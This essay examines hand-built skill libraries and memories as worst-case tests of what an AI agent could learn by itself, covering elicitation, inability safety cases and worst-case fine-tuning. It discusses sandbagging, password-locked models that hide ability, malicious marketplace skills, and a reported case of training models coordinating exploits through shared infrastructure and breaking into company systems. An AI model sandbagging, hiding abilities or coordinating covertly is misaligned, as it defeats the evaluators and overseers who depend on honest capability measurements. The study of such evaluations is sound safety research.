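# Hand-Built Skill Libraries and Memories as a Worst-Case Test of What an AI Agent Could Learn by Itself

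## Agents that keep notes and skills, and why evaluators want a worst case

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps. It opens files, runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, files and instructions and controls what the model sees of its earlier work. Many agents now keep notes on what went wrong last time, scripts that worked, and written procedures for common jobs. An agent's memory state is everything it carries into a task outside the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training sets).

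Safety evaluators test whether agents can do dangerous things, such as breaking into a computer network. They usually test from a fresh start, running the agent in a clean environment with an empty memory state, then recording the score and wiping everything. An agent that has worked for months, however, may have accumulated many notes and skills. A test that begins with a filled memory state is called a warm start, and evaluators have to decide where the contents should come from. One proposal is that a red team (a group that plays the opponent in a test) writes and installs the best skills and notes it can, then treats the resulting score as an upper limit on what the agent could have scored with skills and notes it built up alone.

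### What a memory state holds

A skill is a reusable set of written procedures, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can load for a class of tasks. Anthropic's October 2025 post *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a format that several harnesses now share. Each skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a short description. At startup, the harness shows the model only the name and description of each installed skill. If the model judges a skill relevant to the task, it reads the rest of SKILL.md. Longer skills include more files, which the model opens only when it needs them.

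Anthropic's example is a skill for PDF documents. The instructions for filling in forms are in a separate file, so an agent that only needs to extract text does not read them. The folder also has a Python script that lists a form's fields, and the agent can run it without loading either the script or the PDF into its context, the text a model can take in at one time. Anthropic therefore calls the amount of material a skill can hold "effectively unbounded". But an agent will not open a skill unless it recognises from the description that the skill is relevant.

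*SoK*, a survey of skills in language-model agents (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes skills from tools, plans and episodic memories. A tool is a single operation, such as a web search. A plan lasts for only one task, and an episodic memory records what happened. A skill records how to act, and the survey's definition also requires a condition for when it applies and another for when it has finished.

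A lesson is much smaller. It is a short note that the agent draws from a past attempt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that fails a coding problem three times, reviews the failures, and writes that it keeps forgetting to handle empty input lists. On the next attempt it reads the note and checks for them. In the version that *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) describes, a lesson is typically 20 words or fewer, and the agent keeps only a few, such as five. Other agents keep a playbook, a long list of strategies, warnings and code fragments that they edit after each task.

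### From written self-criticism to skill folders

Lessons of this kind go back to *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). Its agent attempts a task and receives a score, often just pass or fail. The model then writes a paragraph on which action was the mistake and what it should have done, and reads it before trying again. Shinn and colleagues tested the agent on 134 simulated household tasks in text, such as finding a spatula in a drawer or moving a knife to the cutting board. With written reflection, the agent had solved 130 of them after 12 rounds of attempts. Without reflection, the same agent also retried, but stopped improving between the sixth and seventh rounds.

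Those lessons helped with the task that had produced them. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) wanted knowledge that would carry over to new tasks, so in *Voyager* they built an agent that plays the video game Minecraft by writing code. GPT-4 proposes a task, writes a program for it, runs the program and reads the errors. When a second copy of GPT-4 confirms that the task is done, the agent stores the program in a library under a description of what it does. For each later task, the agent retrieves the five most relevant programs.

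Wang and colleagues also gave the finished library to a different agent, AutoGPT, an early form of warm start. With and without the library, each agent tried four unseen tasks three times. AutoGPT succeeded in none of its twelve attempts alone and in four with Voyager's library. Voyager succeeded in eleven of twelve attempts even without the library, which mostly reduced the number of prompting rounds it needed. Twelve attempts are a small sample, but they suggest that a library that mainly saves time for one agent can let another solve tasks it would otherwise fail.

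Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, reduced the idea to a loop of two steps. Given problem xᵢ and memory Mᵢ, the model produces an answer:

yᵢ = Gen(xᵢ, Mᵢ)

Then the model, under different instructions, rewrites the memory:

Mᵢ₊₁ = Cur(Mᵢ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

Cur isn't given the correct answers, so the model has to judge for itself what to keep. One test was the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24. In a variant of the loop that also looks up similar earlier problems before answering, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 10% to 99%. Early in the sequence, it had written a short program that tries every combination, and it kept reusing that program. With the same instructions but an empty memory, it reached only 19%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose only from 12% to 14% because it kept doing the arithmetic by hand.

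Memory can also get worse with use. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a model that rewrote its whole memory after every task on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps. After 60 steps, the memory held 18,282 tokens (word fragments) and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the memory to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored with no memory. Their own system, ACE, stores the memory as separate bullets, each with counters for how often it helped or harmed. After a run, one model call draws lessons and another turns them into a few new bullets. Ordinary code then merges these into the list, so the model never rewrites the whole memory.

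Agent Skills appeared the same month as ACE, and the format spread quickly. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, counted 2,014,000 public skills, compared with about 37,000 in a snapshot from January 2026. They removed duplicates within each source but not between sources, so the new figure counts a skill twice if it is on both GitHub and a marketplace. It also includes skills that may have no users, and it doesn't separate skills that agents wrote for themselves from those that people wrote. *EvoSkill* (2026) describes today's skills as mostly written by hand. Anthropic hopes that agents will eventually create, edit and evaluate their own skills.

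### Elicitation and the inability argument

Capability elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task. Evaluators write better prompts, supply better tools, allow more attempts and sometimes train the model further on the task. They do this because a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the test failed to bring it out. Developers do not always show that they have ruled out the second explanation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 50% on this criterion because it committed to intensive elicitation but did not justify that its evaluations were comprehensive enough.

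A low score matters most when someone bases a safety claim on it. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) distinguish several forms of this argument in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. An inability argument is that the system cannot do the dangerous thing even with every safeguard removed. A control argument is that it cannot do so with the safeguards in place, and a trustworthiness argument is that it would not do so even if it could. They chose inability for their template because it is the simplest and best understood, and noted that developers at the time largely relied on it.

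*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out what an inability argument has to establish. A red team first lists the ways the system, or someone using it, could cause unacceptable harm. It then designs proxy tasks, which are harmless tasks that any system able to cause the harm could also do. The system must fail these tasks even after further training on them, and there must be reason to think that such training brings out hidden ability. The red team must also be about as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and the AI itself. Finally, AI systems must remain incapable "even as they learn or are modified during the deployment window".

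A fresh-start test gives little support to that premise about learning. *Safety Cases* gives the example of a system that keeps training on conversations with biology professors until it infers steps it had not known. An agent with a memory state can pick up procedures in a similar way while its weights stay as the evaluator tested them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which draws on safety engineering in other industries, stresses that a safety case covers a system's whole life up to decommissioning. A score from the first day therefore has to hold for that whole period.

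The remedies in *Safety Cases* include monitoring capabilities after release and demonstrating a margin of safety, so that the system is still far from the dangerous level when it enters use. Monitoring can detect a new ability only once the agent has it. A margin is better, but a fresh-start score is a poor basis for choosing its size. On the Game of 24, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet started two points apart, and the same method added 89 points to one and two points to the other. Suzgun and colleagues also found that smaller models benefited little, because they produced too few correct solutions to build a useful memory.

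For a particular danger, evaluators need an upper bound on what an agent might learn only while the agent still fails at the dangerous task from a fresh start. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects early safety cases to rest on inability and later ones to need other arguments, because improving models will eventually cross the capability thresholds.

### An invented example

An imaginary agent attempts a ten-step task and handles eight of the steps reliably. At step 4 it must send a date to a server, and it picks the wrong format nine times in ten. At step 7 an export tool reports success although it has saved an empty file, and the agent carries on regardless nine times in ten. From a fresh start, the agent completes the whole task one time in a hundred, so an evaluator who runs it twenty times has about an 82% chance of seeing no successes.

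Now the agent can keep notes. Its first run fails at step 4, the server's error message gives the expected format, and the agent writes that format down. The second run gets past step 4 but fails at step 7. The agent finds that the exported file is empty and notes that it should repeat the export and check the file size. If the two notes raise its success at each of those steps to 95%, it now completes the task about 90% of the time. More fresh attempts would not have revealed this improvement, because each would have started without the notes and run into the same two mistakes.

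### Letting the agent learn, or writing the memory for it

An evaluator who suspects such a gap can do a free run, in which only the agent writes to its memory, and measure the result. This gives the most direct evidence, but it is slow and has no natural end point, since an agent that has done 500 tasks could always do 500 more. The run may also stop at a bad moment. Someone who measured the AppWorld agent right after its memory collapsed would have concluded that memory does harm.

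The alternative is a curated state, which evaluators assemble to make the agent as capable as possible on the tasks of concern. In the loop above, they replace M with their own text and skip the months of Cur. For the ten-step task, a red team that knows the server and the export tool could write both notes in a few minutes.

Hand-written notes save time, but their score can be higher or lower than what the agent could reach by itself. If the agent has no way to inspect the exported file, it would never learn why step 7 fails, and it could not reach the red team's 90% by itself. The same problem could arise in a real system. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 14% on the Game of 24 through its own notes, but it would probably have scored far higher if an evaluator had placed a ready-made solver in its memory. For a safety claim, the dangerous error is a score that is too low. On its fifteenth run,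 the agent might happen to find a command that replaces steps 3 to 8 and that nobody on the red team had thought of. The hand-written notes would then score below the agent's own, and the supposed ceiling would be too low.

People sometimes call a curated state "adversarial". The adversary here is the evaluator, who deliberately sets up the worst case and wants the agent to do as well as it can. Security researchers instead use the word for attackers who plant harmful skills. Jiang and colleagues describe the ClawHavoc campaign, in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills got into a major agent marketplace and stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

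It is unclear whether a curated state gives a credible ceiling on what free runs would reach. Li and colleagues provide some support, having found that human-written skills raised agents' scores while skills the agents wrote for themselves lowered them. But those agents wrote their skills just before starting the task, and the ceiling has to cover what an agent could learn over months of trial and error.

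## Saying exactly what the curated state is meant to bound

When a red team installs its best notes in an agent and measures a score of 12%, it knows that this agent succeeds about 12% of the time with these notes. To treat 12% as a ceiling, the team has to say which other scores are supposed to lie below it. "Whatever the agent could learn by itself" is too vague, because one agent with a week of practice and no internet access will learn far less than a thousand agents that pool their notes for a year.

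### The claim in symbols

Let P(m) be the agent's success rate on the dangerous tasks when it starts with memory state m. The model, the harness, the number of attempts and the token limit stay the same for every m. The evaluators choose an accumulation budget B, which sets the tasks, tokens, time, tools and feedback the agent may use to build its memory. The budget determines which states the agent can reach in a free run, and how often it reaches each one. Two free runs with the same budget can produce quite different notes, because the model's output is partly random and an early discovery can change the rest of the run.

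Call the score of a free run S. The obvious choice for S is P(m) at the end of the run, but memories can deteriorate, as the AppWorld agent's did. An agent in use could do harm on any day, so S should be the highest P(m) at any point in the run. If c is the curated state, the claim is

Pr[S ≤ P(c)] ≥ q

where q is a high proportion, such as 95%. At that setting, at least 95% of free runs within the budget never reach a memory state that beats the red team's. P(c) is then at least the 95th percentile of S.

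An inability argument also requires a low P(c). Let τ be the success rate at which the evaluators would call the agent dangerous. If P(c) is below τ and the claim above holds, at least 95% of free runs stay below τ. But if P(c) is 70% and τ is 20%, the inability argument fails, even though the agent might never get past 5% by itself. So a high curated score doesn't show how much the agent would learn by itself.

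### Why a high quantile, and for each kind of harm

Suppose the agent scores 2% in 90 of 100 free runs, and in the other ten it finds a useful trick and scores 60%. The average is 7.8%. A curated state that scores 10% beats that average, but one run in ten scores six times as high as the curated state. An inability argument can't rest on the average, because it also has to cover the runs where the agent finds the trick.

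Nobody could establish a bound on the single best run, although it would be safer. A language model generates each token partly at random, so in principle almost any text, including the red team's own notes, has some tiny chance of ending up in its memory. The best possible run is therefore about as good as the best notes anyone could write, whatever the budget. A high quantile excludes these extremely unlikely runs but still includes a discovery that occurs in one run out of ten.

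The more agents will be in use, the higher q must be. If each of 20 independent agents has a 5% chance of beating the curated state, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. To keep that chance at 5% for a thousand independent agents, q would have to be about 99.995%. Checking that directly would take tens of thousands of free runs, so a developer with many agents in use will have to rely partly on a wide gap between P(c) and τ.

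An average over tasks can also hide a failure of the bound. For example, there might be two kinds of dangerous task, stealing passwords and copying the agent to another server. If the curated state scores 30% on the first and 0% on the second, it averages 15%. If a free run scores 2% and 20%, it averages 11%. The curated state has the higher average, but its 0% on copying hides that the agent can learn to copy itself 20% of the time. An inability argument has to rule out every harm on the red team's list, so the bound must hold for each kind of harm separately. The red team can write a different curated state for each kind.

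An individual task needs its own bound only if success on it would be a catastrophe. With 200 tasks, some free runs will beat the curated state on some of them by luck alone, so requiring the bound to hold for every task would be too strict.

### What fixes the accumulation budget

Five choices do most of the work.

| Choice | A narrow budget | A wide budget |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks | 50 tasks unlike the dangerous ones | 5,000 tasks, some closely related to them |
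| Feedback | Only what the tools return | A verifier scores each attempt, or a person explains each failure |
| Internet access | None | Open, including public skill marketplaces |
| Length of deployment | The operator wipes the memory every week | One memory lasts a year |
| Sharing | Each copy has its own store | A thousand copies write to one store |

Feedback matters because an agent can't correct a mistake it doesn't know about. In the earlier ten-step example, an agent that believed the export tool's false report of success would count the task as done and write nothing down. A verifier, a program that decides whether a task was solved, would report a failure and give the agent a reason to look for the cause. A person could instead explain that the file was empty. The agent would get the lesson immediately, but the person would have done most of the work of learning it.

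Internet access has a similar effect. An agent with open access may find skills that others have published, so "what the agent could gather alone" includes a good deal of other people's work. The red team has to match that work too.

The length of deployment is better measured in tasks than in weeks, since a busy agent may do as many tasks in a day as a rarely used one does in a month. Length is also the choice an operator can most easily enforce. If the evaluators tested for a budget of 500 tasks, the operator can wipe the memory after 500 tasks or repeat the test before going on.

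The bound treats copies that share a store as a single free run with a very large budget. Suppose each copy has a 0.1% chance of finding a dangerous shortcut during its run. Among a thousand copies, the chance that at least one finds it is about 63%. With a shared store, all thousand may then have the shortcut by the next task, whereas with separate stores it stays with whichever copies found it.

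Evaluators also can't assume that copies set up to be separate actually are. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a 2026 case in which models that OpenAI was training used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits. OpenAI patched the immediate weaknesses, but within days agents had recreated the channel, and they later used it while breaking into systems at OpenAI and at another AI company, Hugging Face. B should include sharing between copies unless there is direct evidence that isolation works.

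A usable claim includes all of this, as in "With this model and harness, no internet access, pass-or-fail feedback, one store per copy and a wipe after 500 tasks, the curated score for each kind of harm is at least as high as the 95th percentile of scores from free runs."

### Three ceilings that are easy to confuse

We can distinguish three ceilings on what an agent can do: with only what it can gather alone within B, with the best skills and notes a user could install, and after someone changes its weights through further training.

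A user should be able to make an agent at least as capable as it could become by itself. A user who can run the agent for as long can copy any notes it writes for itself, improve them and install them in another agent. The user can also add things the agent would never have found. Someone who holds the weights can do all of this and also train the model, so in principle they can reach the highest capability. In practice, a particular training run may produce a weaker agent than good notes would.

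A curated state directly measures what the agent can do with notes that skilled people installed, so it is closest to the user's ceiling. An evaluator can treat its score as an upper bound on what the agent could learn by itself only by also arguing that the red team did at least as well as the agent would have. Suppose the agent fails at an attack alone but succeeds with a fifty-page manual that only an expert could have written. The score is then too high as an estimate of what the agent would learn by itself, but it reflects a real danger if the developer plans to sell the agent to people who can install their own skills.

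Which ceiling matters therefore depends on the safety claim. If an agent works inside one company and only the agent writes to its memory, the agent's own ceiling matters. For a public product, the user's ceiling matters as well. If the developer publishes the weights, or a thief could take them, neither kind of memory test is enough.

### The red team as a stand-in for future learning

Clymer gives the reasoning behind such bounds in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from Redwood Research, a group that works on controlling AI systems. The post defines a capability evaluation as an upper bound on how badly a model could score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment, which is stricter than a test score. The evaluator chooses the measure, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) that a model inserts into company code each month. The evaluator then builds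 a similar but harmless task, gets the model to do as well as it can, and extrapolates from the result to the real deployment.

In the third step, the evaluator replaces an untrusted person or model with a "bounding adversary" that is at least as dangerous. If the worry is a human attacker, a red team takes the attacker's place. Whether this works depends mostly on how the red team's labour and skill compare with the attacker's. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. If the worry is the model itself, the evaluator replaces it with a modified version that behaves as badly as the original might in use. The modification might be training that removes sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test.

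With a curated state, the red team takes the place of the agent's own future learning. This mixes the two cases, because people do the work but stand in for a process inside an AI system. The people no longer clearly have the advantage in labour, since five of them working for 20 days put in about 800 hours, while a thousand copies of the agent running for a month put in 720,000. The red team's advantages are that it knows which tasks are dangerous, can inspect the test environment and can ask experts.

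Skill is hard to compare too, because agents and people work differently. Redwood Research notes that agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, called the scoring function about eight times as often as humans did. A person writing a note for an agent might advise it to think carefully and check the score once, when the agent might do better by checking constantly.

The substitution needs these premises:

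1. The agent uses the curated notes. It opens the right skill, follows it and doesn't hold back.
2. The red team has matched the agent's likely discoveries. For nearly every useful thing a free run would turn up, the curated state contains something at least as useful.
3. The notes suit this model, which can act on them about as well as on notes it wrote itself.
4. The test tasks represent the dangerous ones, so that a state that does better in the test also does better at the harm.
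5. In use, the agent stays within B, and its weights and harness don't change.

The word "nearly" in the second premise comes from q. The red team has to show that the states it failed to match occur in at most 5% of free runs, but it doesn't have to list every state the agent could reach.

The fourth premise is a problem for any inability argument. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) requires either tests that cover every capability that could let the system cause harm, or strong grounds for thinking that failure on the existing tests predicts failure on the missing ones. Skill at one task doesn't always carry over to a related one. Memory makes this worse, because a note can improve one narrow ability without improving related ones.

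The fifth premise comes from a restriction in Redwood Research's original argument, which considers only stationary deployments, where the model and its environment are fixed. For a deployment that changes, Redwood proposes treating each period as stationary and repeating the evaluation as conditions change. But an agent with a memory changes its own conditions every time it writes a note. Evaluators can instead test a fixed, curated state, chosen to be at least as capable as any state the agent will reach during the period.

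### Can a test give an upper bound at all?

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can't establish an upper bound on an AI system's abilities. Success at a task shows that the system has at least that much ability. But a system that fails might have succeeded with better prompts, more training or new software, and evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of it.

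Their main example is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software weaknesses. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflows, a common kind of bug in which a program writes past the end of the space reserved for data. Project Naptime then put the same model in a better harness, where it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. Treating the original 5% as a ceiling would have underestimated the model's success rate by a factor of at least 14.

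Barnett and Thiergart add that a model can learn from material in its context. A system that has some of the skills for a dangerous task might pick up the missing ones, and a system that narrowly fails at every part might improve just enough at each to succeed. They consider this problem worse for autonomous systems than for human misuse, because an AI system acting for itself might use abilities that no human evaluator discovered, whereas evaluators of misuse need only find what human attackers could find. They conclude that if systems learn new capabilities by themselves, people should stop thinking of them as having a fixed capability profile.

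All of this applies to a curated state, and I think the objection succeeds against a ceiling with no stated limits. The claim above is narrower because it covers one budget and one deployment for a limited period, and allows for a stated share of exceptions. A participant in the forum discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* makes a similar distinction, arguing that it isn't possible to strictly guarantee a model will never do something, whatever elicitation techniques people invent later. The participant says a range with a 95% upper bound is achievable, and developers can agree to treat the model differently when that bound crosses a threshold.

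In the Naptime result, people improved the harness. A fixed deployment excludes that, and a developer who changes the harness has to run the test again. But an agent that can save scripts could build some of that better software itself and keep it as a skill. That improvement would fall within the budget, so the red team would have to think of it too.

Evaluators can also check the narrower claim. If free runs beat the curated state clearly more often than one time in twenty, the claim at q = 95% is false. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, recommends a similar check for ordinary evaluations in its 2024 example guidelines for elicitation. In that check, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to raise the model's score dramatically, and ideally a second team then tries to find one.

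Two difficulties remain. First, a discovery may be too rare to appear in the free runs and too strange for the red team to imagine. The best protection against this is a large margin below the threshold. *Safety Cases* requires such a margin for inability arguments because improvements in the software around a model after release are hard to rule out, and the same reasoning applies to improvements in its memory. Second, a sandbagging model could hide an ability both with the red team's notes and in the free runs, so comparing the two scores would not reveal this. Evaluators need separate evidence that the model is trying.

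### What rules and guidance ask for

The most detailed official standard is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. AI developers who sign its Safety and Security chapter (European Commission, 2025) can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most advanced models. Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use elicitation that is at least state of the art and to minimise the risk that it draws out less than the model can do. Its examples are fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and changes to computing power at the time of use, rate limits, scaffolding (the software that guides the model through a task) and tools, but it does not list memory or skills.

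Appendix 3.2 sets two minimum levels of effort. Signatories must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model. They must also match the context in which they expect people to use it, for example with equivalent scaffolding or tools. On a natural reading, the second requirement already covers memory. If a developer sells an agent that keeps notes for months, a test with empty notes doesn't match how people will use it. In its published answers to common questions, the European Commission cites this paragraph of the appendix as one that applies to agents, but describes its thinking about agents as preliminary.

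Other parts of the chapter also affect the budget. Developers must apply a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation and for capability improvements after the assessment. They must update their report to the EU's AI Office when a model's capabilities change materially, for example through further training, extra tools or more computing power. The list of examples is open-ended but doesn't mention a growing memory. For their most capable models, developers must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, so six months is a sensible default for the length of deployment in B. The chapter also gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, which is short for a red team that has to anticipate half a year of learning.

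Developers' own frameworks work on a similar principle. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025, quotes one company's commitment to fine-tuning, multi-agent setups, prompt optimisation and whichever tools most improve performance. The company also promised to scale its effort to the resources of the relevant attackers. The reviewers scored this 75% and asked what resources the company assumed attackers had and how much computing power it spent on fine-tuning. The quoted commitment doesn't mention memory or skills. Developers revise these frameworks, so an evaluator should check the current version.

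The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reported practice with Appendix 3.2. It records practices such as flexible token limits in cyber evaluations. Its categories come from the Code's own list of techniques, so a developer that tested with a filled memory would have no obvious place to get credit for it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes its approach in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Its researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study, prevent answers from leaking into the test, and report failures as well as successes. They use elicitation techniques such as better prompts, external tools, choosing the best of several answers, and groups of model instances that criticise one another. UK AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much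 as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. It also matches techniques to the skill and resources of different attackers. The description covers what a model can do within a task but not what it might carry from one task to the next.

METR's guidelines come closest to addressing memory, but they implicitly assume that an agent starts each task fresh. If an agent fails because it lacks a few generally useful facts or tips, METR recommends that evaluators supply them, since adding the same text to every prompt would fix the problem. If it fails because it lacks a hint specific to one task, METR counts that as a real limitation. This distinction is fair for an agent that forgets everything. But an agent with memory can write down a server's date format the first time it encounters it, so a failure counted as a real limitation may last for only one attempt. METR describes the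 recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

None of this guidance specifies how much effort is enough. Too much effort is also a problem, because a high score can trigger burdensome safeguards. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that such safeguards often restrict beneficial uses or slow development, and says developers should apply them when the risk justifies these drawbacks. For misuse, evaluators can base their effort on the attacker's resources. When the agent does the learning, there is no attacker to use as a reference, so evaluators have to choose B and defend it themselves. They can document that choice under the European Commission's chapter, which requires developers to report the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for calling a model's risks acceptable would no longer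 hold, and a 501st task without a wipe could be one such condition.

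## What fine-tuning teaches about worst-case tests

Fine-tuning is an established way to look for a model's worst case. Evaluators train the finished model further, which changes its weights, and choose the training to make it as good as possible at the dangerous task. A curated state applies the same idea to an agent's notes. Fine-tuning has a longer record, so there is more evidence on when its scores are a good upper bound.

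### How a fine-tuned score becomes a ceiling

The evaluators first collect tasks that resemble the danger and split them into a training set and a test set. The model trains on the first and doesn't see the second until the end. In supervised fine-tuning, the training set contains worked answers, called demonstrations. An optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, makes many small changes that raise the probability of those answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no worked answers. The model makes its own attempts, a verifier or another scorer rewards the good ones, and the optimiser makes similar attempts more likely. Evaluators often hold back another small set of tasks and use it to decide when to stop, because a model that trains for too long starts to memorise its training tasks.

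Finally, the evaluators run the trained model on the test set. A high score is evidence of a general ability, since the model can't have memorised tasks it has never seen. The evaluators treat the score as an upper limit on what other people could train the model to do. If the model still fails after skilled people with plenty of computing power have trained it in the dangerous ability, people with less skill and computing power probably couldn't make it succeed either.

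That inference depends on the training having worked. Bad data or a badly chosen method can leave an ability hidden, and then the ceiling is too low. Training may also teach the model something it could never have done before, in which case the score overestimates what the model could do without the training.

### Testing the method on abilities of known size

Nobody knows the best an ordinary model can do, so we can't tell how close fine-tuning came to it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding abilities whose strength they knew. They trained a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In the coding experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to write code about as badly as one with 1 billion when the password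 was missing. They then fine-tuned the locked model without using the password and compared its score with the score it would have got with the password.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from. Training on one type of maths problem also unlocked the other types, even when each type had its own password.

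Recovery was less reliable when the demonstrations came from a weaker model. The locked model then did better than its teacher but often stayed well below its own hidden level, and more demonstrations didn't close the gap. This matters for any model that is better at a task than the people who write its demonstrations. RL had a different weakness, since it can only reinforce successes the model happens to produce. It recovered most of the coding ability, but on maths the locked model's starting attempts were so poor that RL had few successes to reinforce.

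Greenblatt and colleagues warn that abilities hidden in other ways may be harder to recover. In a toy task, unlocking models that had learned the lock from the start of training took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models that had learned it afterwards. They also consider their models a poor test of prompting, because they did nothing to make the lock resist clever prompts.

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They tested ordinary password-locked models and a tougher kind they built using circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce a certain kind of output. Prompting recovered the hidden ability of both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's ability on a code-generation task. A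 curated state is text, like a prompt, so it could miss an ability locked in the same way. However, the lock was artificial, and nobody knows how often abilities are this hard to recover in models that weren't trained to hide them.

### OpenAI's worst case for an open-weight model

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b. Anyone can retrain published weights, so testing only the released version would have underestimated what misusers could do with it. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore fine-tuned a near-final version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an adversary who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

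The cybersecurity half follows the steps above closely. The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden string. The researchers trained the model by RL on 264 challenges, mostly from high-school and college competitions. They used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop training and saved the professional-level challenges for the final test. Since the model could browse the web, they blocked sites that contained solutions.

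Training improved the score on the professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. Other methods, such as training on another model's successful solutions, added at most four percentage points. The gains in biology were larger but came mostly from better web browsing and from the model no longer refusing to answer. Overall, the fine-tuned model remained below o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had judged to be under its "High" danger level. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b didn't reach that level in either area.

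In cybersecurity, the model failed mostly because it misjudged how long a tool was allowed to run, wasted time on slow commands or gave up on promising approaches too early, rather than because it lacked security knowledge. A short note could plausibly fix the first problem. But Wallace and colleagues found that the model made too little use of hints, so it might have ignored the note.

The researchers list several reasons why they might have fallen short of the model's maximum capability. Their training data was fairly small and had gaps, and restoring knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out earlier might have helped. They also used a simple harness, although other researchers had improved results with one that helps the agent keep track of its state. So even expensive fine-tuning may miss gains that an agent could get from better notes.

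To build some of the biology data, the researchers deliberately used more expertise than a novice would have. They say this helps them estimate an upper bound on what a novice could do.

METR (2025) reviewed the method from outside and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. It judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the urgent ones. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for calling a model "High". OpenAI said only that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, without sharing them. Outsiders could therefore see the estimated ceiling but not τ, the success rate that the ceiling was supposed to stay below. METR's recommendations were also limited to changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and OpenAI had to approve the published account.

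### Did training reveal the ability or create it?

When a model scores higher after training, the training may have taught it a new ability or brought out one it already had. The difference matters for estimating what the model could do without that training, but not for estimating what a fine-tuner could achieve. The same question comes up when notes raise an agent's score.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure the difference. The idea is that a model needs little information to start using an ability it already has, and much more to learn a new one. Their measure starts from the model's loss on an example, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. A probability of 1/16 gives a loss of 4 bits, and a probability of 1/2 gives 1 bit. For n training examples, excess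 description length is

EDL = Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ (ℓᵢ − L)

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model first trains on it, and L is the finished model's average loss on new test examples. The sum adds up how much worse the model was along the way than it was at the end.

Suppose two models each train on eight examples. Both have a loss of 4 bits on the first example and finish with a test loss of 1 bit.

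| | Loss on examples 1 to 8, in bits | Total | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability already present | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 11 | 11 − 8 = 3 |
| Ability missing at first | 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 | 23 | 23 − 8 = 15 |

Comparing scores before and after training would show no difference between these models. But the first needed one example to identify the task, while the second took in five times as much information. Pure memorisation doesn't count towards EDL. If the labels are random, the model can memorise them without improving on new examples, and the expected EDL is zero.

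With more data, EDL per example should fall steadily if training is eliciting an ability, and may rise at first if it is teaching one. Donoway and colleagues report that companion experiments with small models match this pattern. When they taught a model a prerequisite skill first, the information it needed for the target task fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. However, EDL depends on the training method, and its definition doesn't set a threshold in bits between eliciting and teaching. Their analysis also covers only supervised fine-tuning. EDL can't be applied directly to a curated state, because notes don't change the model's weights.

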